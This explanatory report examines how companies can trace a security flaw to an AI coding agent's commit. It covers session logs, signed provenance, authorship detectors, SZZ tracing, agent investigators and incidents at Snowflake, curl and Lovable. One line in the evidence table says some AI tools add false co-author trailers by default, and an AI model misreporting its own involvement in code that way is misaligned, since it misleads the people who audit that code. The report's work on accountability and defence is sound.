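The session log is the fullest record, since it can show which files the agent opened and what the agent tried before settling on an answer, but it is often the first to be deleted. Anthropic's documentation from October 2025 gave 30 days as the default time Claude Code keeps transcripts on a developer's machine. The bookkeeper found the invoice flaw after four months, when a log kept for the default period would already have been deleted. The developer can also edit a local log, so a company that wants to rely on it has to copy it elsewhere soon after the session ends.

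A digital signature makes later changes detectable. In-toto is an open format for signed statements about software, each tied by a hash to the exact content it describes. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of security requirements that uses these statements for builds, with the build service signing a description of the source code it started from and the program it produced. For the billing company, this would link the program on the server to the commit it was built from.

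SLSA's standard build statement has no field that records whether an agent wrote the source commit. In-toto lets users define new kinds of statement, so a company could add one that names the agent, the model and the session.

A signature proves who made a statement, but the statement can still be false. If the signing key is on Nadia's laptop, she or any program running under her account may be able to sign anything. A cloud agent's maker could instead sign the record on its own servers. Nadia would then be unable to alter it, but the company would have to trust the maker.

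Horikawa and colleagues recommend signed commit metadata as a record that survives edits and squash merges. But a squash merge creates a new commit that the old signature doesn't cover, so the platform that performs the merge would also have to sign a statement listing the original commits.

### Identifying agent commits without a record

When nobody kept a record, an investigator could try to identify an agent's work from the commit itself. Horikawa and colleagues tested this on 7,837,946 commits from 1,226 public projects, drawn from three periods: before AI assistants, after assistants became common, and from June 2025 to August 2026, when agents were also in use. The researchers identified 169,761 agent commits by their accounts and trailers, 83% of them from Claude Code. They then masked those signatures and trained detectors to separate agent commits from human ones of the same period,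 testing them only on projects absent from the training data.

They measured performance partly by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen agent commit a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. The best result was 0.859, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect.

Most of the detector's performance came from the commit message. In a typical project, the median message was 73 words for Claude Code and 10 for humans. A detector that read only the messages also reached an AUC of 0.859, while one that read only the changed code reached 0.716. Among commits of similar size with messages of similar length, the AUC for Claude Code fell from 0.860 to 0.600. The detector relied mainly on the length of Claude Code's messages, which a developer can change with one instruction.

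An AUC also doesn't show how often an accusation would be right. That is precision, the share of flagged commits that really are an agent's. Recall is the share of all agent commits that the detector flags. At the cutoff the researchers chose, the best detector had a precision of 0.332 and a recall of 0.497, with agents responsible for 5.9% of commits. For 10,000 commits, that works out as follows:

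| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent commits | 293 | 297 | 590 |
| Human commits | 590 | 8,820 | 9,410 |
| Total | 883 | 9,117 | 10,000 |

The first row is the recall times the number of agent commits, 0.497 × 590 = 293. Dividing 293 by the precision of 0.332 gives 883 flagged commits, so 590 of those must be human, which equals the number of agent commits only by coincidence. The detector wrongly flags only about 6% of human commits, but there are 16 times as many human commits as agent commits. An investigator who trusted it would be wrong about two in three flagged commits and would miss half of the agents' commits.

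Some of the 590 may not be errors, because "human" here means only that a commit had no recognized sign of AI. The researchers warn that the labels probably undercount agent activity.

Detectors did worse on agents that weren't in their training data. When the researchers left out Claude Code, the best detector's AUC for Claude Code's commits was 0.524, barely better than guessing. A second detector, which relied mostly on message length and the size of the change, had an AUC of 0.702. At the cutoffs chosen for the other agents, the two detectors found 2.4% and 0.5% of Claude Code's commits, respectively. The second detector's AUC for Copilot also fell from 0.83 in July 2025 to 0.61 in May 2026, then recovered to 0.78 by August without being retrained. The dip coincided with a drop in commits that carried Copilot's usual template text.

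OpenAI's gpt-6-sol, a general-purpose model given 16 labeled examples, reached an AUC of only 0.802 on a sample of 4,000 commits, about the same as the trained detectors.

### Why AgenTag scores 0.96

Ghaleb's detector, AgenTag, appears to do much better, with a weighted F1 of 0.96, but it was tested only on telling five known agents apart. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R), and the weighted version averages the agents' F1 scores in proportion to how many pull requests each wrote. The test included no pull requests written by people, so it couldn't measure how often AgenTag mistakes a person's code for an agent's. Codex raised the average because it wrote 65% of the pull requests and was easy to recognize from how little it writes. The F1 for Claude Code was 0.56.

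Horikawa and colleagues' best detector identifies agent commits poorly, with an F1 of 0.40. Its weighted F1 is 0.92 because human commits carry 94% of the weight.

Ghaleb also tested whether AgenTag could tell if an agent or a person wrote a pull request, which is the first question an investigator would ask. Its F1 was 0.89 on a sample with equal numbers of each. If that means it correctly classifies about 89% of both agent and human pull requests, then among 10,000 pull requests with the same 5.9% agent share, it would correctly flag 525 as agent-written and wrongly flag 1,035. Its precision would be about 34%, almost exactly what Horikawa and colleagues found for commits.

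AgenTag would still find 89% of the agents' work, compared with about 50%. It has more information to use, since a pull request includes a title, a description and often several commit messages. But its AIDev data predates the newest agents.

Neither detector would help the billing company much. If agents made 90% of its commits, guessing "agent" every time would be right 90% of the time. The company needs to know which agent session produced the function, what Nadia asked for and what happened next.

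### A minimum record for one change

To reconstruct the invoice download, an investigator would need roughly the following:

| What to keep | In the invoice case |
|---|---|
| Who requested the task, or what triggered it | Nadia |
| The request and any planning conversation | Two sentences about downloading a PDF |
| The agent, its model version and its standing instructions | Including any rule to follow the project's existing style |
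| The files the agent read | The price-list function |
| The agent's code, separate from later human edits | A function that checks the login but not the clinic |
| Test results, reviews and the decision to merge | Passing tests and Paul's approval |
| The original commits, the merged commit and the deployed version | A link from each to the next |

Companies are most likely to leave the list of files the agent read out of their records. Without it, they may fix a flaw the agent copied but never find the original. The list would still show only that the agent could have copied the flaw, not that it did.

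The logs take up little space. If a complete session log averaged one megabyte and the company made 300 changes a week, a year's logs would come to about 16 gigabytes. Keeping them in the code repository would be a nuisance because every new developer would normally download them all. Participants in the Tracybot study also worried about storage for large projects. It would be better to keep the logs on a separate server and put only an identifier and a hash in the pull request and the merge record. The hash would reveal any later change to the log.

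Separate storage also helps with privacy. A developer investigating a billing error may paste a patient's invoice or a database password into the conversation. Once that text is in Git, it is in every copy of the repository and nearly impossible to delete from all of them. On a separate server, the company can remove the sensitive parts and note that it did so, or delete whole conversations after a few years while keeping the shorter record.

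The logs also show how people work, including how often they ask for help and how long they spend on a task. Some participants in the Tracybot study warned that companies could use such records to monitor developers. The billing company could restrict access to investigations of particular flaws and record who opens the logs. If managers used the logs to rate staff, Nadia could plan in a private chat window and give the agent only the final instruction. The company would then lose the part of the record that explains her decisions.

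## Tracing a disclosed vulnerability to the change that caused it

A complete session log for the invoice download helps only someone who knows which change to look up. When the bookkeeper reports the stranger's bill, the company learns the symptom and soon has a fix, but it doesn't know which of several thousand older commits introduced the flaw. Advisories often link to the fix but seldom name the commit that caused the problem, so the search usually starts at the fix and works backward.

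The company can also use the answer to work out which released versions contain the flaw, and so which customers have to update. Public records often list the wrong versions. *Exploring Early Vulnerability Analysis via Automatic Identification of Vulnerability-Introducing Commits* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traced flaws in C and C++ projects and compared the results with the US government's National Vulnerability Database. It reported 16 entries with incorrect affected versions, and the database's staff confirmed and corrected all of them.

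### Following the changed lines

Researchers call the standard method SZZ, after Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, who published it in 2005. It has three steps:

1. List the lines that the fix deleted or changed.
2. Run Git's blame command on the version just before the fix, to find the commit that last touched each of those lines.
3. Discard commits that can't be responsible, such as any that came after somebody had reported the bug.

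The remaining commits are the possible sources of the vulnerability. Risse and Böhme (2026) point out in *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* that the method assumes the lines a fix removes are the lines that caused the bug.

Suppose the agent created the invoice function in March, and in May a colleague ran a formatting tool that replaced every tab in the file with spaces. In July, Nadia repairs the flaw by changing one line:

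```
 def download_invoice(user, invoice):
-    if user.logged_in:
+    if user.logged_in and invoice.clinic == user.clinic:
         return make_pdf(invoice)
```

Git blame returns the colleague's commit because it was the last to modify the line, though it didn't change what the program does. With Git's option to ignore changes in spaces and tabs, blame would return the March commit. The option wouldn't help if the colleague had renamed a variable instead.

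Nadia could also have written the repair like this:

```
 def download_invoice(user, invoice):
+    if invoice.clinic != user.clinic:
+        return forbidden()
     if user.logged_in:
```

This version deletes nothing, so SZZ has no line to trace and can't identify a commit that might have caused the flaw. Fixes for missing permission checks often only add lines. Nadia could instead build the clinic check into the shared module that loads invoices, which is probably the best repair. If that meant changing existing lines, SZZ would trace the history of a different file and point to people who had nothing to do with the download.

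*Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (Lyu, Kang and colleagues, 2023) tested six versions of SZZ against 76,046 pairs of Linux kernel fixes and the earlier commits they repair. Kernel developers have recorded these links in their fixes since October 2013. Precision and recall were both between 0.40 and 0.60 for all six versions. Between 17% and 18% of the fixes removed no lines.

In more than 13% of cases, the fix and the commit that introduced the bug had no file in common. For example, a developer changed a constant that several files used. Each file then needed a unit conversion, but the developer missed one. The fix changed only that file, and nothing in the file's own history was wrong.

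A fix can change the right part of a file without changing the faulty line. Qi and colleagues describe a memory flaw in the kernel's file-sharing server. The fix added a condition to an existing "if" statement to reject lengths that were too small. SZZ traces the "if" statement, but the faulty line was further down, where the program used the length. Their method, D-SZZ, identifies the value the fix protects and then traces the code that uses it, so it can handle fixes that only add lines. On three datasets totaling 783 vulnerabilities, its recall was 6.6% to 13.6% higher than that of the best older method.

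*Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle* (2021) found that blame can also stop at a revert, a commit that only restored older code. Some bugs have no introducing commit at all. *SZZ in the time of Pull Requests* (2022) found 45 such cases at Mozilla, including one caused by a newly installed operating system. A security flaw could arise the same way if an outside service changed its behavior, and SZZ would still attribute it to someone's commit if the fix deleted a line.

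### Agents as investigators

Coding agents do this search much better than SZZ, partly because they don't have to start from a line the fix changed. Risse and Böhme gave Claude Code a fix and the earlier changes to the files it touched, and asked which change had introduced the bug. On kernel fixes, the agent had an F1 score of 0.81, compared with 0.54 for the original SZZ and 0.64 for the best earlier method. It reduced each fix to a few short text patterns, searched the earlier changes for them and read the matches.

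*Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies* (Kondo, Kondo and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on 79 Java bugs for which developers had named the commit responsible. The agent was given the repository, the fix and a plain request to find the cause, without a list of candidate commits. The original SZZ method flagged 186 commits, of which 52 were right, for an F1 of 0.392. Claude Code flagged about 80, of which about 61 were right, for an F1 of 0.771. An average run took 50 seconds and cost 17 cents. The agent usually started by reading through the commit history, and only 1.3% of its Git commands were `git blame`.

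The researchers then examined the 22 bugs on which Claude Code had disagreed with the answer key at least once. The agent was wrong on six, the answer key was wrong on seven, and the other nine were ambiguous. After the researchers removed the ambiguous cases and corrected the key where possible, the agent's F1 score was 0.938, but a company investigating its own flaw can't leave out ambiguous cases.

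In four of the nine, an early commit contained a harmless mistake, and a later commit triggered the bug by changing how the program used that code. Security flaws can easily arise this way. Suppose the invoice function had started as an internal tool for billing staff, who are allowed to see every clinic's invoices, and somebody later connected it to the customer website. The function did what its author intended, and the later change may have been a single line in a different file. Kondo and colleagues confirmed the later commit's role in all four cases with a test that passed before that commit and failed after it. Such a test can't show which of the two people was at fault, because that depends on what each could have known.

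These were mostly ordinary bugs, and vulnerabilities may be harder to trace. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) used an agent to trace vulnerabilities to the commits that introduced them. It reports that agents improve automatic attribution but do not make it reliable.

### Georgia Tech's Vibe Security Radar

The Systems Software & Security Lab (SSLab) at Georgia Tech applies this kind of tracing to public advisories in bulk. Its tracker covers vulnerabilities disclosed since May 2025 and looks for ones that AI-written code introduced. Vibe Security Radar lists six stages:

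1. Load all advisories from two large public databases.
2. Collect links to commits and pull requests from the National Vulnerability Database.
3. If there is still no fix, search GitHub for commits that mention the vulnerability's identifier.
4. Download the project and run an SZZ-style blame from the fix.
5. Check each suspect commit for traces of 40 AI tools, such as co-author trailers and bot email addresses.
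6. Have a language model work out what the flaw was, then judge whether each marked commit caused it.

The stages don't run strictly in numerical order, because stage four examines only the files that the model in stage six considers relevant to security. The tracker's code repository, Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, describes a more elaborate version that now takes squash merges apart to recover the original commits. A quick screening, which is correct about 80% of the time, removes cases where the AI commits are clearly unrelated, and an agent with access to the project's history investigates the rest.

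The tracker attributed six CVEs disclosed in January 2026 to AI-written code, 15 in February and 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2026). Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* gives about 18 for 2025, bringing the total to 74. The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* (2026) reports that the researchers had analyzed 43,849 advisories and dates the total to March 20, so the March figure covers less than three weeks. A later version of the dashboard, with coverage to March 24, shows 78 cases among 46,831 advisories.

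The 0.17% obtained by dividing 74 by 43,849 doesn't measure the share of vulnerabilities that AI tools cause. According to the dashboard, only 24% of the 46,831 advisories, or about 11,000, have a fix the tracker can use. Among those, the tracker can recognize AI work only if a tool left a mark and nobody removed it. The tracker doesn't cover closed-source products. An advisory outside the 74 may concern code that a person wrote, code that an agent wrote without leaving a mark, or code whose origin nobody could trace.

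Hanqing Zhao, the project's founder, told The Register that the low count reflects blind spots in detection. He argued that Claude Code alone appears in more than 4% of public commits on GitHub, so if AI had caused only 74 of some 50,000 vulnerabilities, its code would have to be orders of magnitude safer than people's. He is right that the count doesn't show that AI-written code is safer, but his comparison exaggerates the gap. The 4% is a share of new commits, while many of the advisories must concern code that predates coding agents.

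Zhao's main example is OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant with more than 300 security advisories. He says that its developers relied heavily on vibe coding but that most of the AI traces are gone, so his team could confirm only about 20 cases. From projects like this one, he estimates that the real total is five to ten times the number detected, or roughly 400 to 700 across open-source software.

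The estimate is an informed guess. The tracker would have found one in 15 of OpenClaw's 300 flaws if AI-written code had caused them all, but nobody has shown that it did, and other projects may leave more of their trailers in place. OpenClaw's 20 or so confirmed cases are presumably among the 74, and would be more than a quarter of the total. Some of the increase since January may therefore come from people examining OpenClaw closely.

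The researchers describe their numbers as a strict lower bound. That is true only if nearly all of the confirmed cases are correct, and they warn on the dashboard that there may be errors. Their test is whether AI-written code helped to cause a vulnerability, which is looser than the "direct result" wording in Infosecurity Magazine's report.

### Why tools that sign their work look worse

Claude Code accounts for 27 of the 35 cases in March, GitHub Copilot for four, Devin for two, and Cursor and a tool named Aether for one each. Zhao attributes much of Claude Code's lead to the fact that it signs its commits, whereas Copilot's in-editor suggestions leave no trace. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) likewise found that Copilot, the most widely adopted tool in its census, was nearly invisible in commit history. The exception is Copilot's cloud agent, which works through its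 own account and had 1,127,201 identifiable commits, more than Claude Code's 850,157.

Suppose two tools each introduce 100 published vulnerabilities, but one signs 90% of its commits and the other 5%. If the tracker catches every signed case, it will report 90 for the first tool and five for the second, although both introduced the same number. To compare the tools fairly, a researcher would need to know how much code each one wrote and how often it signed its commits. The signing rate is hard to measure because nobody can count the commits a tool left unsigned.

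A vendor could improve its record in such a count by turning off its trailer, and a project could do the same by deleting trailers, as OpenClaw's developers did, according to Zhao. Customers who read the tracker as a ranking would reward the tools that make investigations hardest.

### The Snowflake case

In August 2026, a security company misread a trailer and publicly accused the wrong author. The flaw was in a public repository belonging to Snowflake, a data storage company. Whenever anyone opened an issue there, an automated workflow placed the issue's title directly into a command script, so a stranger could write a title that made the server run commands.

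Wiz, a security company owned by Google, has an autonomous agent called Red Agent that looks for such flaws. On June 23 it found this one, exploited it and obtained a credential for Snowflake's internal issue tracker, as Wiz (2026) describes. Snowflake repaired the workflow the same day and replaced the credential the next day. The flaw had been live for five days, and Snowflake says it found no evidence of unauthorized access.

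Wiz said in its August 17 account that an AI had written the vulnerable code. The squashed commit that brought the flaw into the main code listed "Copilot Autofix powered by AI" as a co-author. Copilot Autofix is a GitHub tool that proposes fixes for security warnings.

Wiz's claim lasted about eight hours, according to The Next Web's *GitHub disputes Wiz’s claim that Copilot Autofix wrote a Snowflake flaw* (2026). A reporter at The Hacker News opened the pull request's original commits and found that Copilot had changed a different file. The unsafe change was in a commit dated August 25, 2025, which GitHub credits to a named Snowflake engineer. The squash merge had combined these commits and kept Copilot's co-author line.

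Wiz corrected its post that evening to say that Copilot was a co-author that checked and passed the change without noticing the flaw. The corrected post adds, "It's unclear whether the code-change was AI-assisted." Wiz's technology chief, Ami Luttwak, conceded in ITPro's *Wiz CTO speaks out amid confusion over Snowflake-GitHub Copilot flaw* that Copilot hadn't created the vulnerable lines. "Just looking at co-authors of the PR is not enough," he said.

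GitHub also rejects the corrected version. After an internal review, it said that a person wrote the vulnerable code and that Copilot Autofix had no part in writing or reviewing it. Microsoft owns GitHub, so each company had a commercial reason to prefer its own version.

Part of the disagreement may be about product names. Wiz reports that GitHub Advanced Security, a set of scanning tools, analyzed the vulnerable file and raised no warning, and Luttwak describes this scan as Copilot's participation. Autofix normally responds to scanner warnings, so without one about this file, it would have had nothing to review. The scan could then have missed the flaw, as Wiz says, without Autofix examining it, as GitHub says. But Wiz also says in its post that Copilot itself cleared the change, which GitHub denies, and only GitHub has the logs that could settle this.

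Other accounts repeated the disputed claim as fact. OECD's *AI Agent Exploits Vulnerability Missed by GitHub Copilot in Snowflake Repository* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, states that Copilot Autofix failed to detect the flaw. A researcher who uses such databases to count failures of AI review would include a review that may not have happened.

Nobody has established whether the engineer used an AI tool. A commit under a person's name doesn't rule it out, and GitHub could probably check its own products' logs but not those of another company's agent. It is also unclear who approved the change. The engineer committed it in August 2025, a month after GitHub published guidance warning against this pattern, but it did no harm until somebody merged it on June 18, 2026. A company with a rule like the one that held Paul responsible for the invoice download would also have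 to ask about the merge.

The flaw never received a CVE because it was in the repository's automation and not in any release of the product, so Vibe Security Radar might have missed it. If an advisory had been published, a simple version of the tracker would have traced the fix to the squashed commit, found Copilot's name there and wrongly marked the case as AI-related. The newer version separates squash merges into their original commits, which should prevent that mistake.

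### An order for the investigation

Wiz had not yet found the commit that contained the code when it asked who had written it. It is safer to establish what went wrong first, then which change caused it, and then who or what made that change.

1. **Write down the rule that the code broke.** In the invoice case, a clinic may download only its own invoices. Set aside any part of the fix that has nothing to do with this rule.
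2. **Turn the rule into a test** that fails on the vulnerable version and passes on the repaired one.
3. **Collect suspects.** Trace the deleted lines while ignoring spaces and tabs, then read the history of the whole function and the file. If the fix only adds lines, start with the function. Have an agent search the repository separately, without telling it which commit you suspect.
4. **Run the test before and after each suspect.** If there are many, Git's bisect command halves the range with every run, so 1,000 commits take about ten runs. Old versions sometimes won't build, and an investigator then has to judge by reading.
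5. **Check whether the commit created the flaw or exposed an older one.** If two commits were necessary, record both.
6. **Open squash merges.** Find the original commit in the pull request that contains the lines.
7. **Look up who or what wrote that commit**, using the account, the session log and the trailers.
8. **Search for similar code**, since an agent may have copied the flaw and left the original in place.
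9. **List the affected versions**, which are those released between the introduction and the fix.

The evidence differs a lot in strength. The levels below are judgments, since nobody has measured most of these error rates.

| Evidence | What it supports | Confidence | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test that passes before a commit and fails after it | This change made the flaw exploitable | High | The mistake may be older and previously harmless |
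| A session log that matches the committed lines | An agent wrote the lines | High, if the developer couldn't edit the log | The person may have dictated the code |
| An agent's search of the history | Which commit introduced the flaw | Medium | The agent may choose a related commit |
| An agent's own account on the original commit | The agent wrote the commit | Medium | Anyone can edit the author name |
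| A co-author trailer on the original commit | An AI tool took part in it | Medium | Some tools have added false trailers by default |
| Blame on the fixed lines | Who last touched those lines | Low for the cause | Reformatting, missing code, other files |
| A co-author trailer on a squashed commit | An AI tool took part somewhere in the pull request | Low for any particular line | The tool may have changed another file |
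| Agent instructions in the repository | Somebody prepared the project for an agent | Low | They don't show who wrote a given line |
| A detector's guess from writing style | Possible agent work | Very low | It may mistake a person's commit for an agent's |
| No trace of AI | Nothing | None | Tools and people leave traces out |

*Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) searched for agents' work in the fixes that advisories cite. It makes the point about instruction files and adds that an agent's name in Git can also be a person's name.

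A session log can help trace a flaw further back than a commit can. In *Between the Commits*, Leith (2026) studied a 21,000-line program written entirely by Claude, with all 25 sessions preserved, and built a tool that traces each block of code to the instruction, discovery or correction that produced it. The logs also contained errors that Claude had fixed before committing, which Git never recorded. Leith found that Claude's statements in these sessions about the root cause of a problem were accurate 89.3% of the time. An investigator can use such diagnoses as leads, but should expect about one in ten to be wrong.

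Uncertainty compounds with each step of the trace. If an investigator is 80% sure which commit caused the flaw and 90% sure that an agent wrote that commit, and the two judgments are independent, the investigator can be only about 72% sure that an agent introduced the flaw. If the report gives the two figures separately, readers can see which judgment needs more work.

For the invoice download, blame finds nothing because the fix only added lines, but the function's history leads to a squashed commit from March and then to an original commit with the agent's trailer. The function didn't exist before March, so the company can be highly confident that the flaw arrived with it. If the company kept the session log, it can be equally confident that the agent wrote the function, and it can read Nadia's two sentences. Without the log, it has only the trailer, and its confidence that the agent wrote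 the function drops to medium. The pull request records that Paul approved the change, but none of this evidence shows whether he thought about which clinic could open which invoice.

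## Triaging and repairing the flaw

While the company traces the invoice flaw, any clinic can still read another clinic's bills. Somebody has to triage the bookkeeper's report, which means checking it, deciding how urgent it is and sending it to whoever must act.

| Step | What the billing company does | Does it matter that an agent wrote the code? |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the report | Logs in as one test clinic and tries to open another's invoice | No |
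| Judge reach and severity | Works out who could use the flaw, what they would see and whether anyone has | No |
| Find who must fix it | Looks up which team owns the file | No, though the name on the commit is an even worse guide than usual |
| Contain it | Switches off invoice downloads | Yes, if the agent is still making similar changes unattended |
| Repair it | Adds the missing check and tests it | A little, because a person has to supply the rule the agent didn't know |
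| Search for copies | Looks for the same mistake elsewhere | Yes, it widens the search |
| Publish | Tells the clinics and, if some run their own copy, issues an advisory | No |

If a flaw is serious, whoever is on call should switch off the feature without waiting to find out which team owns it.

### More reports than people can check

GitHub keeps a public database of advisories. Its staff review them by matching each vulnerability to the right software package and checking which versions contain it. *Agents on the Patch Path* counted 10,492 reviewed advisories published in 2026 up to September 23, compared with between 3,376 and 3,693 in each year from 2023 to 2025. At that pace, 2026 would end with about 14,400, roughly four times the earlier number. (A summary of GitHub's own figures on daily.dev gives 4,101 for 2025, so the two counts must follow different rules, but the increase is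 far larger than the discrepancy.)

These figures count advisories, which appear when someone finds a flaw, whether an agent or a person wrote the code. AI tools have made flaws much easier to find, including in code that people wrote years ago. OpenClaw, the largest contributor, accounts for only 629 advisories, so no single project explains the increase.

Private vulnerability reports on GitHub rose from about 550 a week in January to more than 3,000 a week for most of May, according to GitHub's *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records* (2026). From mid-April, the company no longer consistently met its targets for publishing advisories. Its staff can publish a complete advisory within minutes, but when an advisory doesn't list the affected versions, they have to reconstruct the list from commits, changelogs and release tags.

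The maintainers of curl, a program and library for transferring data with billions of installations, have seen this increase in reports. In May 2025 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that the project had never received a valid security report made with AI help and would ban anyone who sent "AI slop" (quoted in Willison 2025). A year later, reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, and their quality was "way higher than ever before" (Stenberg, quoted in Willison 2026). Stenberg wrote in *Daniel's week* (October 24, 2026) that curl received about ten reports a day during one stretch in October.

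Checking a report takes hours to days, but fixing a confirmed flaw is usually quick, according to Stenberg's slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). At four hours per report, checking ten reports a day would occupy five people full time.

Most of that work doesn't confirm a vulnerability. Curl had confirmed about 15% to 16% of its reports as vulnerabilities, according to an April post by Stenberg summarized in daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). Many of the others describe real bugs that give an attacker nothing useful. In his slides, Stenberg says AI is great at finding bugs but still weak at understanding security context.

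Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) describes how the curl team triaged 45 findings from an Anthropic service that scans important open-source projects for vulnerabilities. Anthropic sent all 45 in a single email in November. The team confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs, three as not bugs, and one as completely wrong. The 11% confirmation rate is a little below curl's average for the year, but 41 of the 45 findings pointed to something worth fixing.

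Stenberg's *ignore the slop* (2026) rejects calls to ignore AI-written reports, arguing that they are typically accurate, if too wordy, and that ignoring a real vulnerability because an AI found it leaves users exposed. Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead security for the Go programming language, questions how much maintainers owe the people who report vulnerabilities. His *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026) argues that outside researchers used to earn a quick, courteous response by offering rare insight and keeping it secret, but that maintainers and attackers can now get the same findings from a model, and what maintainers lack is time to work out which ones are real.

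Both arguments seem right about reports from strangers with a scanner, but the bookkeeper used the product and recognized that the bill belonged to somebody else. A company that filters its security inbox by how machine-written or technical a message sounds could easily miss a report like this one.

Since October 26, curl has handled low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public on its GitHub issue tracker and kept only the more serious ones private. Stenberg's *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) explains that the maintainers were overloaded and that outsiders can now help assess reports and write advisories. Each suspected vulnerability first gets a label marking it for assessment, which the team later replaces with a severity label or one that means "just a bug", and anyone can object (Stenberg, *Scrutinize our assessments*, 2026). By November 14, more than 50 reports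 had come in this way, and 18 CVEs were waiting for the next release (Stenberg, *Daniel's week*, 2026).

The billing company shouldn't copy curl's practice of handling minor flaws on a public tracker. Curl accepts that attackers can read about those flaws too. But a flaw that looks minor at first may turn out to expose patients' bills, and by then the report would already be public.

### How Lovable missed a valid report

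An organization can also close a correct report after someone has reviewed it. This happened in early 2026 at Lovable, a Swedish company whose product builds applications from plain-language descriptions.

Users could make a Lovable project public or private, and anyone could originally see a public project's code and its owner's chats with the AI. Lovable later blocked access to those chats. Lovable said in a statement that in February 2026, "while unifying permissions in our backend, we accidentally re-enabled access". People had pasted passwords and customer data into some of the chats.

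Researchers reported the problem through HackerOne, a company that receives and checks vulnerability reports for its clients. According to Lovable, HackerOne's staff closed the reports without passing them on because they thought the chats were meant to be public. SoftwareSeni's *Lovable’s 48-Day Exposure and the 6.6 Billion Dollar BOLA Vulnerability*, which draws on Lovable's incident report, adds that the staff were working from outdated internal documentation.

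A researcher who posts as @weezerOSINT gives a different account in The Stack. He says that he filed his report on March 3 and that Lovable marked it "triaged", then protected new projects but left existing ones open. In his test, he was denied access to a project from April 2026 but got the full source code of an older one. New projects had been private by default since December, which could explain that result even if Lovable had not partly repaired the flaw. Lovable also says it intends the code of public projects to be visible, so the two sides may partly be describing different problems.

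The often-quoted 48 days run from that researcher's report to April 20. The interval is 57 days if measured from the first report, which SoftwareSeni dates to February 22, and 76 days if measured from the faulty change on February 3.

Lovable first denied there had been a breach, then blamed its documentation and then HackerOne, according to The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days*. Its chief executive, Anton Osika, eventually wrote that the company's disclosure process had been broken: "That’s not because of our partners at HackerOne. It’s on us."

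Osika's version is the most convincing. HackerOne's staff could see that the chats were open to strangers, but only Lovable could say whether it intended that. Companies commonly have outside staff review reports first. At GitLab, another large code-hosting company, HackerOne's staff respond to reports and validate them before assigning them to employees, according to GitLab's *HackerOne Process*. This works only if the outside staff have current rules about who may see which data.

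The billing company could make the same mistake. If it wrote in its triage notes that logged-in users can download invoices, an outside triager would compare the notes with the bookkeeper's report and close the report. The company should therefore let only the team that decides how a feature behaves close a report as "intended", and it should look again when it receives a repeat report. The Lovable researcher's follow-up was closed as a duplicate of a report that, by Lovable's account, nobody there was working on.

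Lovable hasn't said whether an agent wrote the February change. The failure would have been the same if a person had.

### Severity and containment

The usual severity scale, CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System), runs from 0 to 10. The score depends on how an attacker reaches the flaw, how difficult the attack is, what access it requires, whether another user has to do something, and how much damage results. The invoice attack works over the internet, is easy, and requires only an ordinary login, with no action by another user. It exposes confidential data but doesn't change or delete anything. Its score under version 3.1 is 6.5, which is medium.

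The calculation doesn't depend on who wrote the code, and the company shouldn't adjust it for authorship. If agent-written flaws got an extra point, the team would sometimes repair one of them before a more dangerous human-written flaw.

The company has reason to treat the invoice flaw as more urgent than its 6.5 score implies, because the score doesn't account for how many clinics use the software or for the fact that a medical bill can reveal a diagnosis. The company may also be able to tell from the access logs whether anyone has exploited the flaw, by listing every download in which the user's clinic differs from the invoice's clinic. One such download is probably the bookkeeper's typing mistake, but 400 in an hour from one account would mean that somebody was working through the invoice numbers.

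The company can contain the flaw simply by switching off the download button, as long as the server also rejects requests sent directly to the web address. Clinics can do without PDFs for a day. If an unattended agent wrote the feature, the company should also suspend automatic merging in that part of the code. Otherwise the agent might repeat the mistake in another feature while the team repairs this one.

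### Finding who must fix it after Nadia has left

Sometimes two organizations disagree about who should repair a flaw. Intruder's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025) describes an older Lovable flaw, rated 9.3, in which applications built with the product had database rules too weak to keep strangers out. Lovable disputes the entry because each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their own application's data. But Lovable could improve the rules its product generates, and each customer could correct the rules in an existing database. The people triaging the flaw can assign each party the repair it can make and leave the dispute for later.

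Inside a company, the usual problem is that the report reaches someone who can't act on it. Suppose Nadia left the billing company in June, a month before the bookkeeper called, and the ticket system automatically assigns bugs to whoever last changed the code. The ticket would go to a closed account, and anyone who looked it up would see that it already had an owner.

Routing by the ownership file avoids this. The day might go as follows:

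| Time | Who | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Customer support | Takes the bookkeeper's call and opens a private security ticket |
| 9:30 | Ines, security team | Opens one test clinic's invoice from another's account, which confirms the report, and starts on the access logs |
| 9:45 | Platform engineer on call | Switches off invoice downloads |
| 10:00 | Ines | Sends the ticket to the web team, which owns the downloads folder |
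| 10:40 | Omar, web team | Accepts the duty to fix |
| 14:00 | Omar | Has an agent write the repair, then reads and tests it |
| Next morning | One reviewer each from billing and security | Approve the repair, because it changes permissions |
| Next week | Nadia's successor and Paul | Explain how the flaw got through and what will change |

Ines gives the web team an hour to accept the ticket. If nobody does, it goes to the head of engineering, who can assign someone. Without a deadline, a ticket sent to a team can go unanswered for as long as one sent to Nadia's closed account.

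Nadia's successor inherited her agent accounts and the duty to answer for what they produced, but may not be the best person to write the repair. Omar knows the code and has time that day. The successor can help by finding the session log with Nadia's original request. Someone could call Nadia, who might be happy to help, but the plan shouldn't depend on reaching her.

Paul shouldn't be the only reviewer of the repair, because he has already looked at this function and found it complete. The billing team's reviewer is more likely to know about unusual cases, such as an accountant who works for three clinics and is allowed to see all their invoices.

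### Who returns to fix agents' work

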